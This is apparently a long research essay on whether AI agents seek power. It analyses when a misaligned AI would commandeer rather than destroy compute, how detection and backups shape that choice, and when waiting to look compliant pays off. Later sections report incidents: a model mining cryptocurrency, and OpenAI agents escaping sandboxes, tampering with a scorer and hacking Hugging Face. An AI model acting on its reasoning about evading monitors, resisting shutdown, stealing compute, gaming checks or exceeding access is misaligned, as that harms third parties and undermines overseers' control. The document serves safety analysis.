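Later writers often state the thesis in terms of power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith argues that agents that are intelligent and strategic enough, and that plan in suitable ways, will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and maintain power, because power helps them pursue their objectives. This claim is part of a longer argument that by 2070 developers will be able to build powerful AI agents and have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive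 to deploy. Carlsmith argues that some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people, and that this will completely disempower humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

An incentive can be too weak to act on. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway.

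Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with randomly chosen desires, and asks which acts are more likely than chance to be rational for her. He finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that give her more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources first would only delay her.

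In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) also distinguishes the claim that agents would pursue power from the stronger claim that they would pursue so much of it that they permanently disempower humanity. He argues that Carlsmith's argument needs the stronger claim. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

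Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power as the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. A new position might expand this range in every direction, so that the agent could do better at any goal it might have. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals will almost certainly prefer such a position, and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. He suggests that compute could expand an agent's range this way, though he concedes that this takes quite a bit of idealisation. His proof doesn't establish how large a risk the agent would accept, so it leaves open whether a real AI would take the risk of attempting a takeover.

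None of these philosophers compares commandeering compute with destroying it. The objection about drawbacks is much weaker in that comparison, because destroying compute has drawbacks too. Either way, the AI must misuse its access and risk being stopped, and an AI with scruples about breaking rules would have them about both.

The burdens of the two options don't cancel completely. Destruction can be over in minutes, whereas an AI that holds a cluster has to hide, arrange repairs and pay for power for as long as it needs the machines. These burdens reduce H, but in the pi example they would have to cancel the benefit of all trillion digits before destroying the cluster became as good as commandeering it. The objection is much stronger against the prediction that an AI will attempt a takeover, since waiting and cooperating avoid most of the burdens.

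### How to count the outcomes

Turner's theorem depends on what counts as a separate outcome. Thorstad shows this by adding a region called Dreamland to a small world from the paper. An agent can enter Dreamland but never leave, and it can only do something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

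Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two replies, both of which weaken their argument. They could accept the result, in which case developers could remove the danger by teaching AIs about Dreamland. Or they could say that any sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then we can infer little from the number of states, and shutdown being a single state is no reason to expect AIs to avoid it.

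The four-fifths figure has the same weakness. Suppose someone divides the wrecked cluster into ten end states, such as burnt, flooded and smashed. There are now fourteen end states, and only four involve a working cluster. The share of random goals that favour keeping it drops from 80% to 29%, although nothing about the machines has changed.

One way around this is to weight goals by simplicity. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* defines a convergent strategy by what would be best for most goals with compact descriptions. Few short descriptions would distinguish a flooded cluster from a burnt one, so counting them as separate outcomes should matter less. This approach needs an agreed measure of compactness, and the result can depend on the language used to describe the goals.

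There is a better reply for the choice between keeping and wrecking a cluster, and it doesn't rely on counting. Keeping the cluster usually leaves the AI able to wreck it later, while wrecking it is irreversible. Tarsney argues similarly that an agent that survives can normally bring about whatever would have followed from its destruction, just by doing nothing. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more.

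An AI that keeps the cluster intact can reach all fourteen end states, while one that wrecks it can reach only ten. Splitting the wrecked state further would raise both numbers by the same amount. H can then fall below N only if delay makes the outcome worse for the AI, or if the AI might lose control of the cluster before wrecking it.

Delay matters to some agents. Turner and colleagues describe a case in which one action leads to a position with three possible end states, and another leads to a position with only two of those three. The first position gives more power on their measure (3/4 compared with 2/3), but going there is optimal for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest. Similarly, an AI that simply wants the machines gone would have no reason to delay destroying them.

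### Random goals and trained goals

Thorstad objects that developers don't pick their models' goals at random. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an equally valid reward function mathematically, but that doesn't mean he could easily have turned out that way. If he had more crimes to choose from, most rearrangements of the values would favour crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, even if most rearrangements of an AI's goals favour avoiding shutdown, training could still reliably produce an AI that accepts it.

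Turner and colleagues partly accept this, saying that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though this may be hard to do. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

Thorstad is fairly optimistic about what training will produce, arguing that language models understand moral reasons well enough to avoid the cruder misreadings of an instruction. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model's answer to a question about its conduct is weak evidence of what it will do when given real tools and a difficult task. The agents that METR assessed, for instance, often overstepped their limits when a task was hard.

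Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose, unless we know more about how their goals arise. His proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated with five outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other four equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving each of the other four with a chance of 1/7.

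An agent that hates one outcome and likes all the others equally prefers being able to rule one out, since it is then certain to get something it likes. Being able to promote one outcome would give it only a 6/7 chance. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers being able to promote it, which gives a 3/7 chance, compared with 1/4 if it can only rule one out. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on its goal. The same is often true of the choice between taking over a cluster and continuing to work for the developer, because each offers possibilities that the other closes off.

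Trained goals probably favour keeping the compute working more often than random goals do. Developers train agents to write software, run experiments and improve models, all of which need working computers. If training goes wrong and an agent ends up caring about high test scores or faster AI progress, it still needs working computers. A model trained to disable computer systems could be an exception.

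Training might also make a model prefer that people stay in control. Suppose such a model rates the outcomes at R = 5, H = 3 and N = 0, and has a 50% chance of success at either commandeering or destroying. Attempting to commandeer is then worth 4, and attempting to destroy is worth 2.5. The model still ranks commandeering above destroying, but being stopped is worth 5, so it has no reason to attempt either.

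### Keeping options and disempowering people

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They haven't proved this, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others. Thorstad points out that power in their sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent could seek it in order to help humanity or save whales. He also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

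An agent may also want power but have limits on what it will do to get it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are sympathetic to this objection, compare AIs to nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares are less reassured. In their model, an agent leaves people's resources alone only if taking them would use up more than they are worth, or if it cares enough about what happens to people. Having more energy available elsewhere in the universe wouldn't stop an agent from taking Earth's, because it could take both. They note that a square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, which they think a powerful agent would be unlikely to pass up.

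Whether one agent's power comes at another's expense depends partly on what they want. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would all defer to anyone who suggested something different. Each friend has complete power over the order, and nobody loses anything by it. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could be sure of getting their choice only if the others couldn't block it.

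A chip that is busy with the AI's work can't do the developer's at the same time. An AI that holds a whole cluster against its developer's wishes has taken power from that developer, but taking power from humanity would require control over much more than one company's machines.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence will predict the most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with nearly every goal. He expects it to predict relatively little in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things the agent wants. The agents inside AI companies in early 2026 were far from having absolute power.

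Whether an AI prefers taking over compute to destroying it doesn't depend on how much power it wants. An AI that would borrow one idle server overnight can prefer a working server to a broken one as strongly as an AI that wants every data centre on Earth.

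## How detection and shutdown change the comparison

In the inequality p(H − R) > q(N − R), the chances of commandeering (p) and destroying (q) the compute depend largely on how soon the operators notice trouble and how much of it they can undo.

### What happens after an attack

If an AI wrecked part of a cluster, the services running there would fail, and customers and staff would notice within minutes. Engineers would look for the cause and disconnect machines to stop the damage from spreading. They would revoke any tokens and permissions the culprit might have used, then restore the systems from backups. The AI could lose its access early on even if nobody suspected it, because engineers who don't yet know the cause have good reason to stop every automated job.

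The shipping company Maersk went through something similar in 2017, though its attackers were human. They used NotPetya, a wiper, which is malicious software that makes a computer's data unusable. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) gives an account by Adam Banks, who was Maersk's security chief. Staff in the operations centre saw that some offices weren't logging on in the morning and others were suddenly logging off. Banks checked for public holidays and bad weather, then ordered the whole network shut down before he knew what was wrong. The shutdown took six to eight hours because Maersk had 16,500 servers and 65,000 user devices. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

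Maersk recovered partly through luck. NotPetya had infected its Windows machines but not its Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, so the backups survived. The index to them, however, was on an infected server. The company also needed a clean copy of Active Directory, the Windows service that tracks users and their permissions. It found one on a server in West Africa that had been offline during a 48-hour power cut, and collected the drive by company jet. Banks thinks this saved up to four weeks.

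Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. CIO Dive reports that he estimated this would normally take at least six months, and that business volume fell by 20% in the meantime. Banks said that getting everything back online took three months, even with 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, and put the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* gives a figure of at least $250 million.

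### Why lasting destruction is hard

An attack like the one on Maersk would only temporarily leave nobody with the compute (the outcome worth N). The developer would then get its machines back, and the AI would probably be stopped. For an AI that cares about the next ten years, a three-month outage covers 2.5% of that time. The q in the inequality should therefore be the chance of destroying the resources permanently, or at least for as long as the AI cares about.

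Backups can make that chance much smaller. If an AI has an 80% chance of destroying any one copy of the developer's weights and code, and the copies are independent, its chance of destroying all of them is:

- 51% with three copies (0.8³)
- 26% with six copies (0.8⁶)
- 11% with ten copies (0.8¹⁰)

In practice, copies rarely fail independently. Maersk's Windows machines failed together because the same malware could reach and infect them all. The systems that survived were either of a different kind or switched off. Ten backups may be hardly safer than one if the same administrator account can delete them all, but a single disconnected drive can greatly lower q.

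Erasing a server's software leaves its processors intact, so a developer can reinstall the software without buying new hardware. A developer with several sites can also continue its most important work elsewhere while it repairs one of them. Physical damage to the chips would last longer because backups can't replace hardware, but an AI that can delete files doesn't necessarily have a way to damage chips.

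How much this matters depends on the AI's goals. A lower q makes no difference to the AI that calculates pi, but it does to an AI that would rather nobody had the machines than leave them with its developer. Suppose that for this second AI, H = 10, N = 6 and R = 0. If it has a 90% chance of destroying the machines for good, commandeering them is better only if the chance of succeeding at that is above 54%. If backups reduce q to 10%, the chance of commandeering them successfully only has to be above 6%.

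### How long stolen compute would last

Commandeering the compute leaves services running, so no outage prompts an immediate investigation. People can still discover it through monitoring, unexpected bills or missing capacity.

Take an AI that has seized 1,000 processors. If the developer has a 10% chance of discovering this each day and takes the processors back at once, the AI holds them for an average of 1 / 0.1 = 10 days. That gives it

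1,000 processors × 24 hours × 10 days = 240,000 processor-hours

At the rough bulk price of $2 an hour for an H100, these 240,000 processor-hours are worth $480,000. If the AI had destroyed the processors instead, it would have got none, however slowly the developer responded.

For the AI that calculates pi, every hour counts, because the developer can't make it lose the digits it has already found. Other projects are worth nothing until they are finished. For these, p is the chance that the AI can hold the processors until the end:

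| Daily chance of discovery | Project takes 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| 10% | 48% | 4% | 0.008% |
| 50% | 0.8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

An AI could take fewer processors to attract less attention, but this wouldn't necessarily give it more compute. If a theft of 100 processors has a 1% daily chance of discovery, it lasts 100 days on average and again yields 240,000 processor-hours. Taking fewer processors gives a larger total only if the risk of discovery rises faster than the number of processors. A small theft also rules out work that needs many processors at once.

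The calculation assumes that shutdown immediately follows discovery, which isn't always true. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run after another two and a half hours. With the same delay, an AI with 1,000 processors would get about 3,000 processor-hours, just over 1% of the total above.

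A developer may also take much longer to respond. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and hacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, Senator Josh Hawley alleges that OpenAI had learned of the agents' "rogue behavior" and let them continue for weeks before the hack. If a developer took ten days to act after discovering the theft of 1,000 processors, the average total would double to 480,000 processor-hours.

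### How far a rogue deployment could get

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, gives some idea of how long discovery might realistically take. It concludes that rogue deployments could be small but not highly robust. Part of the evidence came from METR researcher David Rein, who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned Claude.

As Rob Wiblin explains in his video for 80,000 Hours, Rein found that an agent might be able to set up an unnoticed deployment big enough for about one copy of an existing frontier model. Anthropic's monitoring was not very likely to catch any one rogue action. But an agent would need many of them to achieve anything significant, and Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. Staff could then find and reverse most of what it had done to prepare for later sabotage.

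The daily chance of discovery is about 33% if discovery takes three days on average, and about 5% if it takes three weeks. The 10% used above is within that range, but 1,000 processors would be a much bigger theft than the one Rein had in mind. Four Blackwell chips, enough to hold one copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, would provide 960 processor-hours in ten days. A frontier company's own model might need several times as many chips, but that would still be a tiny fraction of what the company uses.

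METR reports that Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors couldn't see his notes and would have caught him almost immediately if they could. The most capable models write out their reasoning in ordinary language when a task is hard, so a company can monitor their planning, which Anthropic wasn't doing with Rein's. The models also judged concealment poorly. When Rein gave Anthropic's best internal models 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting the monitoring, they were barely better than chance at telling them apart.

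METR acknowledges that its good relationships with the companies affected the exercise. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. The companies had no right to approve the public report, though, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements.

Evidence from later in the year doesn't settle whether detection has improved. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified this. People can't easily make up for weak automated monitoring. *Senators Press for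 Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often do too much, too fast, for detailed human supervision, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Rein wrote in October that AIs still seemed relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning.

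METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026 but doesn't appear to have published a second round by early November. In October it published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own document. In November METR published a study of how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the study's finding that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The first round's conclusions, from February and March, therefore predate at least three models that a second round might examine.

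### Waiting for a better chance

An AI that expects its developer to discover a theft within days may do better to wait. Let H be 100 and R be 0, and suppose the AI has a 5% chance of commandeering the compute successfully if it acts now. Acting now is worth

0.05 × 100 = 5

If it waits, its chance of success may rise to 30%. But there is only an even chance that it will still be running, with its goals unmodified, when the opportunity comes. Waiting is then worth

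0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15

Waiting remains better as long as the AI's chance of surviving unmodified is above 0.05 / 0.3, or one in six. This threshold doesn't depend on R, provided that being modified is as bad for the AI as being stopped in any other way.

Waiting is also better than destroying for any AI that values a wrecked cluster no more than R, because the worst outcome of waiting is R and the AI still has a chance of H. If the work it does for its developer in the meantime also serves its goals, waiting is better still.

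It's not obvious why the AI's chances would improve over time. A model's weights stay the same unless someone trains it further, so it doesn't get smarter by waiting. The developer might give it broader permissions or put it in charge of more research. METR's November study found "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", but a developer would often give the new responsibilities to a newer model.

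This makes replacement a serious problem for an AI that waits. Anthropic's three models finished training about six weeks apart. If each new model halved the chance that an older one remained in a useful position, that chance would be 25% after two new models and 12.5% after three. Because 12.5% is below the one-in-six threshold, the opportunity would have to come within about four months. This estimate is rough because developers can keep using an old model after training a better one.

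Imminent retraining can make waiting almost worthless. If the AI expects its developer to change its goals tomorrow, even a 5% chance of success today may be the best it will get. Better monitoring could have a similar effect by preventing the AI's chance of success from ever reaching 30%. An AI that expects its successors to share its goals has less reason to hurry, because they can pursue those goals later.

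An AI that waits does the work it is given, so it can look just like one that doesn't want to take over. A developer couldn't tell which kind it had from a year without an attempted takeover. The AI's written reasoning might reveal a plan to wait, as long as the AI can't hide its plans there. But a waiting AI leaves fewer other traces than one that has started to divert processors.

### From self-preservation to resisting shutdown

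These comparisons assume that the AI is worse off if its developer shuts it down. Many writers infer from this that it would resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this inference needs further premises before it can support fears of an existential catastrophe. He is concerned with an AI whose actions would lead to such a catastrophe and which refuses a request to shut down, or tries to prevent the request from being made.

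Thorstad challenges the informal argument from instrumental convergence by pointing out that an agent can have several final goals, one of which may be respect for people's wishes. Staying on could help with one goal and hurt another, so whether the agent would avoid shutdown depends on what its goals are and how much weight each has. A catastrophe would also interfere with many goals, so an agent that normally avoids shutdown might accept it to prevent one.

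Thorstad also examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, someone will press it with probability g. The agent can lower this probability to f by interfering, or raise it by pressing the button itself. Let U be the value to the agent if it keeps running and P the value if it shuts down. For an agent that maximises expected value, interfering is better than leaving the button alone by

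(g − f)(U − P)

This is positive whenever U is greater than P, so even a slight preference for running makes the agent interfere. Thornley proves a more general result, which assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change the agent's preferences. Someone who urgently asks for a shutdown probably has a reason, so the agent should think continuing is more likely to end badly. For example, suppose shutting down is worth 0, while running is worth 10 if all goes well and −1,000 if it leads to disaster. If the agent puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, running has an expected value of about 9. If the request raises that chance to 2%, the expected value falls to about −10, and the agent should shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes may also dislike tampering with the button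 after someone has asked it to stop, which would violate Thornley's assumption. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which finds something disgusting and wants to eat it but drops it when told to.

Neither reply works for an AI that doesn't care about the disaster or the request. Thorstad accepts that premises about such an AI could rescue the argument, but he thinks they need a proper defence. Misalignment alone doesn't establish them, because a misaligned AI may also have goals its developer would approve of.

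A further theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations that an AI never met in training. They assume that the AI is equally likely to have learned any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the AI can keep returning to gives another function, under which a patient AI avoids shutdown. By assumption, the two functions are equally likely. Adding more such states to the situation makes the probability that the AI prefers shutdown arbitrarily small.

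Thorstad rejects the assumption because models carry lessons over to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to respect limits on one cluster should usually respect them on another. However, METR found that agents often overstepped their limits on hard tasks. Thorstad is also cautious about experiments in which models resisted shutdown, because they cover few situations and none with serious consequences.

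His point about catastrophe has little bearing on an ordinary theft of compute. Running 1,000 stolen processors for ten days wouldn't normally threaten humanity, so an AI that only wanted to avoid a catastrophe would have no reason to give them back. His point about several goals matters more, because an AI that gives enough weight to its developer's wishes might return the processors when asked, or never take them. Such an AI could still prefer working processors to wrecked ones.

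An AI that didn't mind shutdown could still have that preference. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents in small grid-based games to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The threat of shutdown wouldn't deter such an agent from destroying a cluster. But it would still try to do as well as possible in a run of any given length, and working machines would usually help.

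Thorstad objects that this kind of training makes agents less useful. In his example, a game lasts two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent with no preference about the game's length presses the button only half the time, however many coins it could collect in the extra moves. If the short game offered one coin and the long game a hundred, it would average about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent would learn to collect all 100. He thinks developers need to know how likely serious shutdown resistance is before they can judge whether preventing it is worth such a loss.

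## AI agents that took computing resources without permission

### A model that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes an early case of an agent taking its developer's compute without permission. The paper is about ROME, an open-source model that writes software and does other tasks with tools. ROME was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks in sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can run code) and training strengthened whatever behaviour earned a high score.

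Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital coins by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its own records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the model was running code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions that led to the traffic.

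According to the team, the model had used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which took capacity away from training and raised costs. In another instance, it opened a channel that could have let an outsider operate the server. The model had not been prompted to do either, and its assigned tasks didn't require it. The team then searched all its logs for similar behaviour and built a set of scenarios to test and improve the model's conduct.

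In its account of the incident, the team doesn't give the number of processors, the hours of mining, the money involved or who would have received the coins. It also doesn't quote what the model wrote while setting up the mining. Readers therefore have to rely on the team's own reading of logs that outsiders can't check.

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. But an action is instrumental only if it serves some other goal, and it's unclear what goal the mining served. The model may have had a use for money that nobody recorded. Or it may have learned from its training text that people who gain access to servers often mine cryptocurrency on them, and repeated the pattern without any plan. In that second case, the incident lends little support to the instrumental argument, even though it looks like what the argument predicts. The processors kept working,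 which mining requires. Training also continued, which may be why the first warning came from the firewall rather than the training results.

### The message board and the July outage

A much better documented case began at OpenAI in May 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole case, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the part between 26 June and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought.

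The investigators had limited access. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the investigators had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. Other agents based on the same model had taken part in the events, and the investigators found that the AI readers sometimes described the behaviour too charitably.

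OpenAI's agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and, in most cases, from the internet. They could install software from an internal package store, a server that keeps copies of software packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and leaving their own. OpenAI had given all the agents a shared credential for the store, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

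By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through the store. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the store, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

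Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store and it stopped working. Neither report suggests that they intended this, and the outage cut off their own messages along with everyone's packages. Each agent added a little traffic, but a large group of agents can wreck a resource that every one of them would prefer to keep. The inequality in the earlier sections leaves this possibility out because it describes a single AI choosing between keeping a resource and wrecking it.

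The outage got a much stronger response than the alert. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had controlled the store. They took the store offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. The agents had kept their access for eight days after an alert about a working server, but lost it within about a day of the server's failure. This is unusually direct evidence for step 4 of the instrumental case, the claim that people notice destruction and respond to it.

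But OpenAI had dealt only with the store, not the model. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again.

The agents more likely started new boards out of a habit in the model's weights than out of a plan to restore what they had lost. Erasing the messages didn't change the weights. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of this activity had been in training while the first board existed. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through channels they weren't supposed to use. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 founded the main new board after getting stuck on an impossible task, and it didn't know that other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier.

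### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents on the new board were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

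Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the targets. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, so they started several large projects to mislead the scorer or tamper with it. Almost everything they took in the following days was for getting past this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags.

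About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent alone sent hundreds of assignments. They also took over a sandbox that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet and a base for later work.

On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face that their owners had accidentally exposed online. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, and the agents hoped to find records there of earlier attempts at similar tests, or clues about the scorer. They got into its servers the next day, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join. About 700 took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. The investigators think that about 95% of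 the attackers ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator access to one cluster, copied four private code repositories and some private data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging service. None of this seems to have helped them much with the scorer.

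Neither report describes agents deleting Hugging Face's data or shutting down its machines. One agent noticed that it had a key it could use to restart or delete machines that were in use. It decided not to because this wasn't part of its task and seemed ethically risky, though it kept using stolen credentials. The agents' conduct fits the prediction that an AI would rather use machines than wreck them, but this agent didn't mention that running machines were more useful to it.

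The attack weakened greatly at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at once, including every important coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators suspect some outside process ended the runs, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found the connection four days later.

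### Administrator rights on a research cluster

Meanwhile, agents had gained more access to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents based on a second unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator rights over the store. Agents also gained administrator rights over the research cluster that the store ran on, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's account is the only source for these events, because they fell outside the dates that Wijk and colleagues examined.

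It is also the part closest to the takeover in the instrumental case. OpenAI's timeline has no entry for agents using the cluster to train a model or run extra copies of themselves. It records that, within about an hour, agents had taken control of part of the test environment and captured a flag. OpenAI's staff started to shut the test down three minutes later.

The agents left the cluster working, but OpenAI could no longer trust it and had to rebuild it, along with a database and the storage. Staff also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 25 July, OpenAI had completely stopped training and using the research model that had led the attack on Hugging Face, as well as models derived from it. It moved the weights to restricted storage. In the inequality, this is R, the outcome in which the developer keeps the compute and has stopped the AI. OpenAI probably wouldn't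 have treated the model more severely if the agents had wrecked the cluster.

The agents gained time by using the resources instead of wrecking them. The first note on the board dates from 12 May and the final shutdown came on 20 July, so agents had some use of the store for about ten weeks, with a short break after the outage. That is longer than the days or few weeks that METR's David Rein expected a misaligned agent to last inside Anthropic. The difference is probably due more to how people reacted than to how well the agents hid. OpenAI's staff saw some of the activity on 26 May and again on 27 June, but according to the report, the leaders responsible for security hadn't grasped what the messages meant. OpenAI acknowledges in hindsight that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals. The calculations in the previous section assumed that a developer acts once it discovers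 a theft, but in this case the developer also had to recognise that the theft was serious.

### The agents that gave up their own runs

Many of the projects on the board depended on agents willing to risk failing their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". In some, an agent tried to disable the program it was supposed to break into, because other agents wanted to know how the test system would react. Disabling the program would almost certainly make the agent fail its task, since it had no way to restore it. In others, an agent arranged for the board to receive information about the scorer after its own run had ended, too late to use the information itself.

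One agent agreed to run a test that might crash it and promised to report the result. It never did, and its transcript ends right after the test. Within about ten minutes, the other agents had concluded that the loss was permanent and were telling everyone not to repeat the test.

Some agents tried to recruit volunteers that had little of their budget left. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent reminded it that its own score was already lost and that the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer concluded in its reasoning that it should go ahead, but the investigators couldn't confirm that it ran the experiment. A different agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

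It thought its utility was near zero because it had already seen its flag, and expected the scorer to fail it for that. Many volunteers were in the same position, which made their sacrifice much cheaper than it looks. Suppose that an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. If it volunteers, it gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain

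300 × 0.01 = 3

The agent will therefore volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 0.02 / 3, or 1/150, of its own. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at more than a fifth of its own to volunteer. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer behaved more like the second. Minutes before handing in its work, it cancelled its own experiment because it decided the experiment was too likely to spoil its result.

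The volunteers clearly weren't trying to preserve their own runs. Bostrom's point about copies makes this less surprising, but it doesn't explain what they were trying to preserve, if anything.

The model itself is one possible beneficiary, since most of the agents were copies of the same research model and a volunteer was mostly helping near-duplicates of itself. But agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also used the board, and neither report describes an agent trying to copy the model's weights somewhere safe or stop OpenAI from replacing it.

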